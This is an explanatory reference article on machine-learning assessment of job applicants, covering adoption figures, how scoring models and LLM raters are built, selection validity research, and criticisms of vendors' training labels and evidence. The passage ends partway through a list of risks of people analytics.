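# AI assessment of job applicants and the quality of hiring decisions

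## How employers select applicants and where algorithms enter

AI assessment of job applicants is the use of machine learning to score them. The software estimates skill, personality or likely performance from CVs, test answers, recorded interviews and sometimes faces or online activity. Employers use these estimates to decide whom to reject, interview and hire. The practice is part of people analytics, the use of data and statistical models to make decisions about workers and applicants.

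Psychologists summarized 85 years of research on selection methods in 1998, so the field already had ways to tell good methods from bad ones when the newer algorithmic tools arrived. The most important standard is decision quality, meaning how well employers choose the applicants who would do the job best, judged by later performance, retention or output. A tool can save recruiters a lot of time without improving decision quality.

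### From application to offer

Large employers usually hire in stages, rejecting some applicants at each one. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its *Key findings* (2026) describes a company that recruits apprentices and graduates once a year and gets around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. That is too many people to interview, so the company gives everyone who meets the basic requirements an assessment of personality traits it considers desirable for the role.

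Algorithms often enter before anyone applies. Job boards choose which advertisements to show each person, and software ranks the results when recruiters search databases of profiles. Once somebody applies, a chatbot may answer questions, collect basic facts and book appointments. Fixed rules, which involve no judgement of the person, then remove applicants who fail yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether they have the right to work in the country.

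Next, software ranks the CVs by extracting jobs, dates, skills and qualifications from each one and comparing them with the job description. Applicants near the top may then take scored tests or games. The tests are often ordinary reasoning or personality questionnaires on a screen. The games are less conventional. For example, a player might earn points by pumping up a balloon but have to stop before it bursts, and the software turns the pattern of pumping into a score for risk-taking.

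A person used to take over at the interview stage. In an asynchronous video interview, the applicant records answers to set questions with no interviewer present, and people or software score the recording later. An AI interviewer is a language-model system that questions the applicant live, by voice or text, and adapts its follow-up questions to the answers. Human interviews, reference checks and an offer usually follow.

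Software can infer personality from social media posts or a photograph at any stage of hiring, and the applicant need not do anything or even know about it. None of the employers that spoke to the ICO appeared to use AI on biometric data, for instance to detect emotions in video, but they had volunteered to talk to a regulator and so were not a random sample.

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* found that most automation came early in hiring, before applicants had any direct contact with a human. It was concentrated in jobs with very many applicants and in graduate schemes, where CVs contain little information. The report concludes that many of the employers probably let software make decisions without meaningful human involvement.

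The early use of algorithms in hiring matters because later stages cannot repair an early mistake. Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 representative works on recruitment software, that if a system's first search misses a qualified person, even a perfect ranking of the remainder cannot bring that person back. The same is true of a CV screen, because however good the final interview is, the employer can choose only among the people who passed the screen.

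### How many employers use these tools

Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring differ widely. SHRM, an American membership body for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 27% of respondents' organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in HR. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it somewhere in HR. SHRM does not sell screening software, but it does sell training in AI.

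The 27% figure covers interview scheduling and job advertising as well as scoring, so the share of employers that score applicants is presumably lower. The data are unweighted, and SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. The sample also seems to over-represent organisations that use AI, since 62% of respondents said that theirs used it somewhere. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper based on a nationally representative survey, puts the share of firms using AI in any business function at 18% between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. So 27% is a fair guess for organisations big enough to employ HR staff, but too high for firms in general. Sync NI's *Graduates embracing AI but employers are slower to adopt* reports a 2025 Ulster University survey in which only 4% of employers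 in Northern Ireland had introduced AI into recruitment.

In SHRM's survey, 56% of respondents said they do not formally measure whether their AI investments in HR have worked.

### How developers build a scoring model

Until about 2023, an "AI score" nearly always came from a model trained for the purpose, and many still do. Suppose a call-centre company wants to predict which applicants will make good agents, and has records on 4,000 past hires. It would build a model roughly as follows.

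1. The developers collect the inputs: the CVs, test answers, game clicks or interview recordings that those 4,000 people supplied when they applied.
2. They turn the inputs into features, which are numbers that a model can use. Years of experience is a feature. So is speaking rate, or a long string of numbers that stands for the meaning of a paragraph.
3. They choose a training label, the outcome that the model is to reproduce. It might be customer ratings after six months. It might also be a recruiter's rating of the interview, or simply whether the person got the job.
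4. An algorithm fits the model. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum of the features, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores come as close as possible to the labels.
5. The developers test the model on people whom they held out, perhaps 800 of the 4,000. A flexible model can memorise the quirks of the people it was fitted to, so only its accuracy on the held-out group is worth reporting.

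Nearly everything depends on the third step. The held-out test measures how well the model reproduces the label. If the label is a recruiter's opinion, a high score means the model imitates recruiters well, including any prejudices in their past judgments. Developers have a practical reason to settle for such labels. As Zhao and Wei explain, clicks are plentiful but weak evidence, while offers and successful hires are sparse and arrive late. One candidate-search system in their review raised its click-through conversion rate by 17.29% in a live experiment. This is solid evidence about clicks, but it doesn't show whether anyone hired through the system was good at the job.

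A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text that can read, write and rate documents. Using one lets an employer skip most of these steps. The employer writes a prompt containing the interview question, the applicant's answer and a rubric that describes weak, middling and strong answers. The LLM returns a rating, usually with a written justification. The rubric replaces the records of past workers and the training label, so a firm with no data can start the same day.

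A prompted LLM is convenient, but unlike a trained model, it hasn't been tested against even a poor outcome measure unless somebody decides to run that test. Its ratings can also shift when the employer rewords the prompt or the vendor replaces the underlying model. Research on school and university essays gives some idea of how much this matters. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviews 65 studies and finds that agreement between LLMs and human raters varied greatly with the prompt, the trait and the model, sometimes within a single study. A detailed rubric and sample essays were associated with stronger agreement. GPT-4 usually agreed with human raters more than GPT-3.5 did. Both models are now several generations old, so agreement has probably risen since, though it only measures how closely an LLM matches human markers' opinions.

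Many products combine the two approaches. Zhao and Wei describe systems in which an LLM extracts the requirements from a job description and a smaller trained model, which is cheaper to run, ranks the applicants.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Psychologists use a set of terms to describe how good a score is, and the evidence on AI tools is hard to understand without them.

Reliability is how consistently a measure scores the same person across occasions, questions or raters. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of supermarket cashiers' speed, measured in items processed per minute. Speed in one week correlated .80 with speed in another, and averaging four weeks raised the reliability to .95 because lucky and unlucky weeks cancel out. Supervisors' ratings, the usual measure of job performance, are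 much less reliable, averaging about .61 across raters for ordinary jobs and .46 for managers. This lowers the apparent accuracy of any method that researchers check against those ratings.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the trait or skill it is named after. A video tool's "extraversion" score could instead measure how close applicants sit to the microphone. If each applicant sits at the same distance every time, the score will be highly reliable even though it doesn't measure extraversion.

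Criterion validity, usually shortened to validity, is the correlation between a selection score and a later outcome such as job performance. Zero means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. The values in this field look small. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a validity of .40 means that about 63% of the applicants in the top half on the score would also be in the top half on performance. A validity of .20 gives 56%, and random selection gives 50%.

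The selection ratio is the share of applicants accepted at a given stage. According to Times Higher Education's *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* (2025), 155 large British employers recruited just over 31,000 students from more than 1.8 million applications, a ratio of under 2%. The graduate-careers site Prospects Luminate reports an average of 140 applications per graduate vacancy.

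Range restriction is a distortion that arises because an employer sees outcomes only for the people it hired. If a test has a validity of .40 among all applicants and an employer hires the top 10% on that test alone, the correlation between scores and performance among its employees drops to about .18. They all have high scores, and the small differences between those scores explain little of the variation in performance. An analyst who looked only at staff records would wrongly conclude that the test barely works. Developers who train a model on past hires have the same problem, since they have no performance data for rejected applicants.

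Computer scientists mostly report AUC instead of a correlation. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random successful candidate above a random unsuccessful one. Suppose a firm hired five people, and three stayed for a year while two left. There are six ways to pair a stayer with a leaver, and if the model scored the stayer higher in five of them, its AUC is .83. Random guessing would give an AUC of .50 on average. If "successful" means better than the median worker, and model scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, a validity of .20 corresponds to an AUC of about .59, and .40 to about .68. An AUC is only as meaningful as its definition of success. Zhao and Wei add that it can improve without changing the shortlist, for instance when a model gets better at ranking applicants who would not have made the shortlist anyway.

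### How well the older methods predict performance

A 1998 article by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter was the standard reference on selection for two decades. It summarised meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Schmidt and Hunter judged other selection methods by how much they added to a test of general cognitive ability. In 2022 Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens published a revision that changed both the estimates of how well each method predicts job performance and the ranking of the methods.

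The 2023 follow-up by Sackett and colleagues lists the two groups of estimates side by side. All are correlations with overall job performance. Because a method can work well in one firm and badly in another, the last column gives the low end of the range that should contain the middle 80% of true validities.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Revised estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
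| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | .35 | .38 | .26 |
| Work sample test | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | .05 |
| Conscientiousness | .31 | .21 | .02 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |

Most of the validity estimates fell by about .10 to .20. The estimate for structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers against the same rubric, fell from .51 to .42, but they were still the best single predictor. The estimate for unstructured interviews, where each interviewer asks whatever comes to mind, fell by half. The estimate for conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and dependable, fell from .31 to .21. The other Big Five personality traits are openness, extraversion,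 agreeableness and neuroticism (or its reverse, emotional stability), and general questionnaires for these do worse, at between .06 and .11.

The validity of cognitive ability tests may be lower still. The data behind the 1998 figure were all at least 50 years old, and Sackett and colleagues cite a newer meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century that estimated it at .23. That paper suggests the decline may be because fewer jobs are now in manufacturing and teamwork is a larger part of good performance. Ability tests also show the largest gap between Black and white applicants of any method in the comparison, which raises the risk of adverse impact, a markedly lower pass rate for one group than for another.

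The methods at the top of the table sample the job itself, or knowledge of it, while measures of general traits sit lower down. This weakens the case for software sold on its personality profiles. Empirically keyed biodata is more encouraging for AI assessment. The employer asks applicants about their life history and work experience, and weights each answer by how well it correlated with later performance among past employees. This is effectively a scoring model trained on actual job performance, and at .38 it has the highest low end in the table.

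### The argument over the corrections

The drop came mostly from one statistical step. Researchers know that range restriction and unreliable ratings both shrink correlations, so they correct for them. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the reliability of the ratings removes the effect of rating error. For range restriction the simplest formula is

corrected validity = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)),

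where r is the correlation among employees and U is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees.

A good part of a test's published validity can depend on one assumed number, the spread of employees' scores relative to applicants' scores. In a hypothetical study, a test correlates .25 with supervisors' ratings, and the ratings have a reliability of .60. Correcting for the ratings' unreliability raises the correlation to .32. If the analyst then assumes that employees' scores are only 70% as spread out as applicants' scores, the estimate rises to .44. If the true figure is 95%, the estimate should have been .34.

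According to Sackett and colleagues, the figure used to correct for range restriction usually came from the wrong kind of study. In a predictive study, an employer tests applicants, hires some, and measures their performance later. The scores of those hired may vary much less than those of all applicants, and researchers can measure this restriction because they have the applicants' scores. In a concurrent study, researchers test current employees who were hired by some other route, so their scores should vary nearly as much as applicants' scores. About 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent, but earlier researchers applied the large correction from the predictive studies to all of them. The 2022 revision omits the correction wherever there is no sound basis for it, on the principle that it is better to underestimate than to overclaim.

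In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied that range restriction can matter in concurrent studies too, and set out the conditions under which it does. Sackett and colleagues accept that such conditions exist. But they calculate that, for restriction to matter, the new test would have to correlate above .70 with whatever the firm originally hired on, and the firm would have to have hired 10% of applicants or fewer. They find it implausible that the average study met these conditions. A separate response, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, favours correction whenever the information for it exists. However, most of the original studies never recorded how the employees got their jobs.

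This answer does not fully resolve the critics' objection. Employers sometimes study a test they already use for hiring, and then all the staff in the study have passed that test. Leaving out a correction also assumes that restriction is zero, which is itself a guess. The ability figure of .31 is the most open to doubt. Firms often select on ability or something close to it, so the figure may be too low for the jobs in those older data. The case for structured interviews is more secure, because they are at or near the top on either set of numbers.

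To improve on the method it replaces, an AI tool needs a validity above roughly .19 for an unstructured interview or .42 for a good structured one. Competent employers combine methods, and six standard ones together reach .61 on the revised figures, or .56 without the ability test. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues could not rank games, asynchronous video interviews or automated essay scoring because there was not yet a body of validity studies on them.

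### What validity is worth

A difference between .20 and .40 sounds academic. A short calculation turns it into better or worse hires. If an employer picks from the top of the list, then

expected performance of hires = validity × average standardised score of those selected.

A standardised score is the number of standard deviations an applicant scores above or below the applicant average. Predicted job performance is also measured in standard deviations. When scores follow a bell curve and the employer selects the top 10%, the people selected have an average standardised score of about 1.75. With a validity of .20, they will perform 0.35 standard deviations above the applicant average (1.75 × .20), and the typical hire would outperform about 64% of the applicant pool. With a validity of .40, those figures rise to 0.70 and about 76%.

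| Share of applicants taken | Average score of those taken | Gain at validity .20 | Gain at validity .40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.53 | 1.07 |

The selection ratio matters as much as the validity. A filter that lets 80% of applicants through improves the average performance of those selected very little, even when it is accurate, while a mediocre score that cuts 10,000 applicants to 100 improves it by half a standard deviation. This is why automated screening appeals to employers. An employer cannot hold 10,000 structured interviews, so the fair comparison for an inexpensive score with a validity of .20 may be a quick look at each CV, or a lottery.

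The same arithmetic applies to hiring without software. Validities of .20 and .40 are close to the revised estimates for unstructured and structured interviews, so a firm that hires one interviewee in ten could roughly double its gain by asking everyone the same questions and scoring the answers properly. The improvement is not guaranteed, because the 80% range of validities for structured interviews is .18 to .66, which gives gains of 0.32 to 1.16 standard deviations at that selection ratio.

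Real gains will usually be smaller than those in the table. The formula assumes that the employer follows the ranking strictly and that everyone who gets an offer accepts it. If the highest scorers take jobs elsewhere, the average score of the people who start work falls, and the gain falls in proportion.

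## The case that algorithms choose better than recruiters

Psychologists and sociologists were comparing formulas with expert judgment long before anyone used software to read CVs. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole from Illinois prisons. For each person, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime, age and number of previous offences, pointed towards success. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, even though they left many cases undecided.

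Supporters of algorithmic hiring think recruiters are in much the same position as those psychiatrists. They argue that fixed rules combine facts better than people do, and that software is more consistent. They also argue that automation makes good assessment methods cheap enough to use on every applicant, and that a model's mistakes are easier to find and fix than a recruiter's.

### Formulas against experts

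An employer with test scores, interview ratings and a work history for each applicant has to combine them into one decision. Usually somebody looks at everything and forms an overall impression, which psychologists call holistic or clinical judgment. The alternative, mechanical combination, applies the same rule to every applicant, such as adding up the scores. A person can still conduct the interview and rate the answers, because the rule replaces only the overall impression.

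The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early comparisons between formulas and experts in a 1954 book. There were 16 to 20, depending on how strictly one counted, and the formula at least roughly matched the expert in all but one. Grove and Meehl later wrote that the exception contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces passages in which Meehl cautions that nearly all the studies predicted success in education or training, reoffending, or recovery from psychosis, and that too little was known about how skilled the experts were.

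By 1996 there were 136 usable studies comparing the predictions of formulas and experts. Grove and Meehl found that formulas did clearly better in a little under half of them and experts did clearly better in eight. The rest were roughly ties. A clear difference was one such as 60% correct predictions against 50%. In most of the studies the experts had extra information that the formula did not use, and experience made little or no difference to how they compared with it. A sceptic could fairly reply that the experts often did about as well as the formula, but Grove and Meehl think a tie should count for the formula because it is usually cheaper.

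Most of this evidence is about medicine, prisons and universities. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 25 samples of workers and students for whom both an expert and a formula had made predictions. They tried to match the information available to each, and did not let the formula use anything the expert lacked. The figures below are correlations between the predictions and the later outcome.

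| Outcome | Samples | Expert | Formula, best weights | Formula, new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| University grades | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

The last column allows for the accuracy that fitted weights lose when applied to new people. It is the safer estimate for an employer that sets its weights once and never updates them. On that estimate, the formula keeps a large advantage in predicting job performance but has none in predicting advancement. If the employer hires the top 10% of applicants, raising the correlation with job performance from .28 to .40 raises the average performance of hires from 0.49 to 0.70 standard deviations above the applicant average. Kuncel and colleagues did not correct these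 correlations for unreliable performance ratings, so they are not comparable with corrected figures such as the .42 for structured interviews.

The job-performance result comes from only nine samples and fewer than 1,400 workers. One of the nine is a comparison between two meta-analyses, and it is unclear whether the experts in one had the same information that was used in the formula in the other.

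A bigger problem with using this result to justify AI tools is that it doesn't show whether software can produce good measurements from a CV or a video. The inputs were things like ability tests, personality questionnaires, interviews and simulated work exercises. In five of the nine samples, the "formula" was just an equally weighted total or average, which an employer could calculate in a spreadsheet. The result does strongly support combining good measurements by rule.

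Kuncel and colleagues think inconsistency is the main reason experts predict less accurately than algorithms, even though experts know the job and often know more about the applicant. A recruiter might give work history a lot of weight for one applicant and very little for the next. Researchers can estimate the average weights a judge uses and apply them to everyone. This "model of the judge" usually predicts better than the judge. Studies find that the judge's departures from the average weights, which the model removes, contain little or no real insight.

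In one study in Meehl's book, skilled readers of case files rated features of each case, and a crude formula combining their ratings correlated .52 with later progress in a new sample of 47 cases. The readers judged the features well enough but could not combine them, and their own overall predictions from the same files had no validity.

### What inconsistency costs

Two recruiters who read the same application often score it differently, and one recruiter's score can depend on the time of day or on who came before. This limits how well the scores can predict anything. If the raters' errors are random and independent, then

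validity of one rater's scores = true validity × √(correlation between raters).

"True validity" here is the validity of the average score from a very large panel of such raters. Suppose that it is .40 and that any two raters correlate .66. The square root of .66 is about .81, so one rater's scores have a validity of about .32. Averaging helps, because some of the errors cancel out. The reliability of an average of k raters is

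kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between two raters. For two raters this comes to .80, and its square root is .89, so validity rises to about .36. A third rater would add only about .01 more.

In this example, an employer that hires the top 10% gains 0.57 standard deviations of performance with one rater, 0.63 with two and 0.70 with no rater error. Adding a second rater for every application doubles the labour. A fixed scoring model gives the same answer the same score every time, so supporters say it achieves the full 0.70 gain at almost no cost.

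The comparison between a model and a large panel of recruiters holds only if both measure the same thing. Some developers train models on recruiters' ratings, which can reasonably be argued to come close. Over thousands of ratings, the effects of individual recruiters' moods largely cancel out, leaving what the recruiters have in common. The trained model could then predict better than any one of them, for the same reason that a model of a single judge's ratings predicts better than the judge. But averaging does not remove prejudices that the recruiters share. A consistent scorer also doesn't correct for the applicant's own ups and downs, so somebody who interviews badly on Tuesday still gets a low score.

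### Reaching every applicant and checking for mistakes

Employers rarely give every applicant a structured interview. Interviewing 10,000 applicants for half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of work for one interviewer. So employers use their weakest methods at the stage where they reject the most people. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Michael Campion, 2025) describes recruiters who skim 100 applications to choose a handful of people to interview.

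Software that scores answers could move structured interviews to the first stage of hiring. Years of experience is easy to read off a CV, but its validity is only .07, so keeping the top 10% of applicants on experience alone raises average job performance by 0.12 standard deviations. If an automated interview had a validity of .30, a hypothetical figure below the .42 for structured interviews by people, the gain would be 0.53. An automated interview could therefore be worth having even if it is worse than a human one.

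Campion cites a 2016 study he co-wrote, in which computer scoring of applicants' written answers saved one organisation $200,000 a year in assessors' time. He also notes that employers collect a lot of text that nobody scores, such as reference letters and personal statements.

Supporters also say that a model is easier to correct than a recruiter. Suppose a CV model gives low scores to people with a gap in their work history. The employer can rescore last year's applications with the gap removed and count how many more people would have passed. Recruiters can't repeat their assessments in this way, because they can't forget the CVs they have already read. According to Campion, employers can also control what goes into a model, for instance by excluding the names of universities, and can examine how much weight each variable gets. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, a set of reading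 notes, includes a 2014 comment that similarly argues that the formulas courts use to predict reoffending, even if they are no fairer or more accurate than judges, are more explicit and public, and so easier to improve over time.

This is a good argument about what employers could do, but SHRM's survey suggests that many do not check. Rescoring also shows whom a model rejects but not which rejections were mistakes.

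### Campion's review of the evidence

Campion's article in *Human Resource Management* is the fullest statement of this case by a specialist in personnel selection. It reviews nearly 20 studies published since 2016, including work by Liff and colleagues on video interviews and by Koenig and colleagues on written and spoken assessments. Campion concludes that there is enough evidence for employers to consider using machine learning. He had no specific funding for the review, but he is an author of several of the studies he relies on.

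His first finding is that machine scores correlate with human raters' scores about as highly as human raters' scores correlate with each other, at around .60. This is enough agreement for a model to replace a second rater, but it doesn't show that either the machine or human scores accurately predict who would do the job well.

The evidence on job performance matters more. Campion puts the validity of machine scores at about .20 before statistical corrections and .40 after them, comparable to tests of mental ability. The .40 seems too high. If performance ratings have a reliability of .60, correcting for that alone raises .20 to only .26. Reaching .40 also requires assuming that employees' scores are about 60% as spread out as applicants' scores, and Sackett and colleagues rejected such large corrections for most studies. Machine scores may well remain comparable to ability tests, since a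 smaller correction would lower both figures. But Sackett and colleagues now put the validity of ability tests at .31 or less, so matching them is less impressive than it used to be. A validity of .26 would be higher than that of an unstructured interview, at .19, but well below that of a structured one.

Campion reports that more than a dozen studies found no increase in adverse impact, meaning the models did not widen existing gaps between groups, and that some found a slight reduction. He accepts that a model will reproduce any differences in its training data, including those that come from bias. This is hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere that machine learning is "incapable of subjectivity and bias". Only one study, also his own, both improved prediction and reduced adverse impact.

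Campion had other reservations. Several studies had shown that software's personality scores correlate with applicants' own questionnaire answers, but none had shown that those scores predict job performance. Facial features and tone of voice seemed to add little. He expected a vendor's generic product to predict less well than a model built for the employer, and advised against letting untrained staff score applicants with a chatbot. He was most worried about applicants using AI to write their answers, and concluded that employers should stop using unsupervised remote tests unless they take steps to prevent cheating. That complicates the argument about reaching every applicant, because unsupervised remote assessment is what makes it cheap to question 10,000 people.

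### What the case depends on

The case depends on training labels that reflect good work, and past hiring decisions are often poor labels. If a recruiter skims 100 applications and interviews five people, the 95 rejections mostly reflect that nobody read those applications properly. Campion suggests that employers with bad records should spend some time evaluating applicants more carefully and then train a model on the results. Even then, the model would only learn to copy careful recruiters. Campion warns that employers may have no measure of job performance to train on instead, or only ordinary appraisal ratings.

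Conditions also have to stay fairly stable between training and use. Kuncel and colleagues argue that the main parts of jobs change slowly, and that a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy unless a weight flips from positive to negative. This is convincing for a formula that adds up an interview rating and a few test scores, but less so for a model with thousands of variables drawn from applicants' wording. If a well-organised answer used to be a sign of a capable applicant and is now a sign that the applicant used a good chatbot, the old weights could mislead the employer even though the job hasn't changed.

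Finally, as Kuncel and colleagues point out, a valid test that hiring managers ignore costs money and improves nothing. Partial use can have mixed results. In a study described in Meehl's book, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new university students. When they saw a formula's prediction first, they tended to do worse than the formula alone, although the evidence for this was borderline. The weaker counsellors, however, caught up with the better ones once they could use the formula's prediction.

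Few professionals leave the decision entirely to an algorithm. In a 1987 survey of people who assess individual job candidates, only 2% used purely mechanical methods. *Naar een professionelere selectiepsychologie* (Neumann, Niessen and Meijer, 2025), a Dutch article on algorithms in selection, reports that decision makers are more willing to use a rule if they keep some autonomy, and that the results are often still more accurate than holistic judgment. An employer may therefore do better with a rule that its recruiters can adjust a little than with a stricter one that they work around.

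## The case that the scores mislead employers and wrong applicants

The case for algorithms depends on high scores identifying people who would do the job well. Many computer scientists who study hiring software doubt that they do, because of how vendors choose training data and labels. A separate objection comes mostly from philosophers, lawyers and management scholars. They argue that scoring can wrong applicants even when it serves the employer well, because of what employers can learn from a score, how little explanation comes with it, or how many employers rely on the same one. These problems are separate, so a vendor could solve either one without solving the other.

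### What the model learns to predict

The vendor pymetrics scored applicants on online games that measure things like risk-taking and processing speed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained a model for each client. The client chose at least 50 current employees in the role, and their gameplay was used as the examples of success. The examples of failure were random profiles from pymetrics's database.

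The label therefore shows only that someone works for the client, not that they do the job well. A client could choose only its best people, but the training data would still include no employees known to be weak. The model learns whatever separates the chosen staff from people in general. Some of those differences may help with the job, and some may only reflect where the client usually recruits. If most of its analysts had played a lot of video games at university, fast reactions would count in an applicant's favour whether or not they help an analyst.

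A model trained on recruiters' ratings learns recruiters' opinions in the same way. Behaviour on a recruitment site is an even more ambiguous label. Zhao and Wei point out that clicks mix up exposure, preference and qualification. If a recruiter never scrolls down to the fortieth profile, a model may treat the missing click as evidence against that applicant, even though the recruiter hasn't rejected them.

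The same problem affects attempts to check a finished tool. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, note that existing accuracy tests compare an LLM's choices with human ratings or with the people whom employers hired. They consider both poor standards because recruiters also make mistakes and have biases. In their own test, they take a CV that meets a job's stated requirements, remove some of those qualifications or add some that the employer would prefer, and ask the model which version is better. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose the stronger CV in 96% of pairs. Castleman and colleagues call a good result necessary but not sufficient, and the differences between real applicants are rarely so clear.

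How much the label problem matters depends on whose opinions the model copies. A model that reproduced the ratings of careful structured interviewers could keep much of their validity, but the choices of people skimming CVs are much less valid to begin with. The objection is strongest against vendors who don't say whose judgments their model copies.

### When the measure of good work is wrong

Training a model on job performance avoids copying recruiters, but somebody still has to measure the performance. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) notes that many companies don't keep full and accessible performance records, and that job evaluations can be biased against minorities. Psychologists call the difficulty of measuring performance the criterion problem. Supervisors' ratings, the usual measure, are unreliable as well as biased.

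Researchers can correct for unreliability, but bias is harder to deal with because it can make a worse model look better. Suppose half of a firm's staff have a regional accent. Their work is as good as their colleagues', but supervisors rate them half a standard deviation too low. The ratings are otherwise perfect.

| Score | Correlation with supervisors' ratings | Correlation with real performance |
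|---|---|---|
| Ignores accent | .39 | .40 |
| Uses the same information plus accent, weighted to fit the ratings | .46 | .34 |

An employer that compared the two scores with its supervisors' ratings would choose the second, even though it is worse at finding good workers and unfair to half the applicants. Asking more supervisors would not help if they share the bias, because their agreement would make the ratings look more reliable.

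Raghavan and colleagues have some sympathy with vendors here. They say nobody can fully define an objective measure of a good employee, let alone collect data on one. Sales figures or items processed per minute don't rely on a supervisor's opinion, but many jobs produce nothing so easy to count, and sales figures also depend on the salesperson's territory.

### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Employers also have no performance data on the people they reject, so a model can look accurate when the firm tests it only on the applicants the model approved. Suppose a model approves 100 of 1,000 applicants. The firm hires all 100, and 80 turn out to be good at the job, so the vendor reports an 80% success rate.

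The value of an 80% success rate among hires depends on how the 900 rejected applicants would have done. If only 180 of them (20%) would have been good at the job, the model is excellent. If 720 would have been, that is also 80%, and choosing at random would have worked just as well. The firm's staff records can't distinguish the two cases because they cover only the people it hired.

An employer that evaluates a hiring model using only its own staff can overrate a useless model because of the staff's success rate, or underrate a good one because of range restriction.

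Retraining does not necessarily help. If a model rejects everyone with a gap in their work history, the firm will employ nobody with a gap, and next year's training data will contain no evidence that the rule was a mistake.

Raghavan and colleagues report that vendors and their supporters usually reply that subjective evaluations, unrepresentative past staff and an emphasis on "fit" are at least as common in ordinary hiring. This is fair, since recruiters don't find out how the people they rejected would have performed either, and a firm with a model can at least hire a few applicants whose predicted performance is uncertain and see how they do. But the reply only shows that the tools may be no worse than recruiters. In *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of the technology and the law, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023) considered it an open question whether hiring algorithms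 can reduce bias or benefit society more than simpler methods do.

### What vendors published

All of this would matter less if vendors published good evidence that their scores work. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues checked what was available. From 322 recruitment companies, they selected the 18 that sold algorithmic assessments and had informative websites in English, and read everything on those sites. Eleven offered questionnaires, six analysed video interviews and six used games. Eight built models from data on a client's past and current employees, and vendors generally let the client decide what outcome to predict.

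Thirteen of the 18 companies published nothing about validation. Two of the others said they had validated their assessments but gave no details, and pymetrics offered a small case study. Good & Co, the most thorough, had published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questionnaire but nothing similar for the algorithm that recommended applicants based on "culture fit".

By contrast, 15 of the 18 at least mentioned bias. US law may partly explain the difference. Federal guidelines require employers to validate a selection method only when it has adverse impact, so a vendor that removes the adverse impact also ends the legal pressure to prove that the product works.

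The review predates today's LLM tools, and some vendors may have had validation studies that they kept private. But an employer comparing products in 2019 could not have used those studies either.

Critics including Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and Mona Sloane and colleagues call some attempts to infer personal traits pseudoscience. The 2019 review includes the kind of product that can draw this criticism, from a firm called 8 and Above. It profiled applicants on more than 60 traits, and the firm's sample report was based on a 30-second video.

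Raghavan and colleagues make a more cautious version of the argument. Psychologists traditionally started with a reason to think a trait mattered for a job, then designed a test for it. Machine learning can instead find correlations that no expert can explain, such as one between the rhythm of someone's voice and good performance. Such a correlation may disappear when the employer, the job or the applicants change.

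*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) gives a medical example of how this can happen. A system that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans had actually learned to recognise scans from a portable machine, which stamped the word PORTABLE on its images. People with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance, where staff used that machine. The system performed well at the hospital that supplied its training data, but not elsewhere.

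Defenders can reply that prediction without explanation has a respectable history in hiring. Empirically keyed biodata needs no theory of why its weights work, yet repeated tests against job performance have shown that it is one of the better selection methods. "Pseudoscience" seems a reasonable word for a product that scores dozens of named traits with no published evidence, but not for every score that lacks a theory.

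### What an accurate score can do to an applicant

Better evidence would not answer people who object to the scoring itself. Giermindl, Strich and colleagues (2021), in *The dark sides of people analytics*, reviewed 66 academic papers and found that 53 of them discussed the opportunities of people analytics, while few paid much attention to its risks. They set out six "perils":

- An illusion of control, and reductionism. Managers trust the numbers too much and forget that the software measures only part of what people do.
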